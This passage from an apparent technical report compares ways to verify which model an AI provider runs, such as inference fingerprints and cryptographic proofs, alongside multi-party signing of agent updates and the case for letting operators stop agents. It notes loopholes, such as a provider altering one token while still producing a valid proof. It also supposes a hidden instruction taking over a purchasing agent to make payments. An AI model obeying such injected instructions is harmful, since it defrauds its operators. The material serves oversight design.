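Karvonen and colleagues also tested short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but they do not show how the provider chose the words. A provider could write its own text, run it through the correct model and produce a valid fingerprint.

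Recomputation works best with open models. A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt, so an auditor would have to work inside the provider or get access from it.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to convince a customer that it ran a particular model, without sending the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. It then proves that those weights produced a given response from a given prompt.

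*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts the model to whole-number calculations that always give the same result, because exact proofs need exact arithmetic. Its proof covers every token in a response and any random sampling, which uses a seed derived from a number the customer supplies. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the response. A cost of a few cents would be negligible for one invoice.

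The provider would have to serve the converted model, which behaves differently from the original. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, but two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. Sable is also unsuitable for closed models at present, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, according to Solberg's estimate.

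A zero-knowledge proof avoids this leak. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved inference for a model with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by revealing only the values along a path through the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while the earlier system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove inference. Each proof also reveals the weights along its path, which a provider of a closed model may not accept.

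Song's FlashProve-Next is designed for closed models and accepts ordinary rounded arithmetic. It checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation, allowing a small rounding error in each. By default, it is meant to catch a provider that gets at least half of the work wrong. Each check would miss such a provider with probability at most 1/2, so 105 independent checks would all miss it with probability at most 1/2¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider tried 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of ever escaping detection would be at most 1/2⁴¹.

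These odds don't apply to smaller changes, because the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation and just under half of the generated tokens. A provider could change one token from "480" to "4,800" and still produce a valid proof. Lowering the error tolerance to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

Song, an independent researcher, has not shown a full proof for a model as large as the leading closed models. The timed run below also used a mode with only 153 checks.

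| Method | What the check needs | Reported cost | Error figures | Effect of nondeterminism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | Under $0.16 in API charges and 2–8 GPU-minutes for 200 requests | False alarms in up to 6.9% of audits of an honest endpoint; detects 10% substitution 0–100% of the time, depending on the substitute | The alarm threshold must allow for honest variation |
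| Border inputs | API access and earlier answers | $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC of 0.9 | Makes useful ties more common |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, settings and seed | One pass through the model, with no extra work for the provider | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | The threshold must allow for small gaps in the totals |
| Sable | A commitment to open weights, and a provider that serves the whole-number model | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model | About a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance that a false proof passes | None, because the arithmetic is exact |
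| FlashProve-Next | A commitment and proofs from the provider | 450.2 GPU-seconds on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | At most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of missing errors above the limit, in the mode tested | Each operation has a rounding allowance |

The AUC is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

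All of these methods check the model, not the documents it received. If a runtime changed the invoice to 4,800 euros, Sable would correctly prove that the model had read the altered invoice.

### Shared control of updates

A modified prompt or build can be harmful even if the operator's management never wanted the change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates caused the chatbot Grok to run on X with modified system prompts.

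The furniture maker could require several parties to sign each new build and prompt. Suppose the approvers are the software company, the furniture maker and an independent reviewer:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to approve a harmful update | Parties needed to block a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two signatures out of three is a reasonable compromise because it prevents the software company from changing the agent alone, without letting one missing reviewer hold up a security fix.

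The credential issuer has to enforce this rule by refusing builds without two signatures, so the software company must not run the issuer. Changes to the list of approvers should need the same two signatures, or the company could replace the other approvers with its own staff.

### Public notice before changes

The software company could publish each new build 48 hours before the issuer accepts it. The furniture maker would then have time to examine the build, ask questions or withdraw the mandate. TEE_HEE's code provided a simple form of advance notice, since anyone who read it could see that the developers would regain the account after seven days.

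A waiting period also delays urgent repairs. If the company finds a security flaw that lets attackers use the identity key, it should stop the agent at once and restart it when the fix takes effect. The furniture maker can probably manage without automatic timber purchases for two days, but a hospital might not be able to manage without its agent for that long.

Providers of closed models do not always announce changes clearly. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One directly matched a provider's public list of updates, and two others may have been related to a change on the same list. Customers can use such monitoring to check whether a provider keeps a promise to announce changes.

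### Independent hosts

Running the agent on machines with different owners keeps any one owner from shutting it down. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rents computers from anonymous owners. The company Manifold Labs gives each owner an encrypted virtual machine. A key service releases the disk key only after the machine passes attestation, and the machine must attest again about every 72 minutes.

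The key service also records the internet address from which the machine first attested and rejects requests from any other. This makes it harder for an owner to start a copy elsewhere, but it is not strong proof of location because computers in the same building often share an address. An honest owner whose address changes also permanently loses access to the virtual machine.

Manifold Labs still builds the disk image and controls the key service, so the design spreads control of the hardware but not of updates. The hardware's owners are also well placed to attack it physically.

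The furniture maker could also require matching payment orders from two of three independent hosts. No single host could then stop the agent or make a payment. The payment service should compare only the supplier, invoice number and amount, because untampered copies of the model may word their answers differently. Requiring a match does not protect against a false invoice that all three copies receive.

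### The case for letting operators stop and update agents

An agent that nobody can stop may be more dangerous than one whose operator has too much control. If a hidden instruction takes over the purchasing agent, every minute before someone stops it can allow another payment. If the agent's approved code has a flaw, the hardware will protect the flawed code until somebody replaces it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why it helps if more than one party can cut off access. According to Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline of the incident, OpenAI asked for its credentials to be revoked after an internal investigation. It then learned that somebody had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack. If OpenAI had been the only party able to revoke them, the agents would have kept that access for longer.

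Stopping an agent usually gives the operator less power than changing it. The software company can delay a payment by switching the agent off, but this doesn't let it sign a false order. The furniture maker could therefore let any one of the three parties stop the agent but require two signatures for an update. Restarting an unchanged build would need only a fresh attestation and the latest log state from the witness.

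The operator could still abuse its power to stop the agent, for example by halting it whenever the supplier is about to receive a discount for early payment. A signed record of each planned stop, with a reason, would help the furniture maker notice a pattern. If the company cuts the power without such a record, an outside party can still notice the missing heartbeats.
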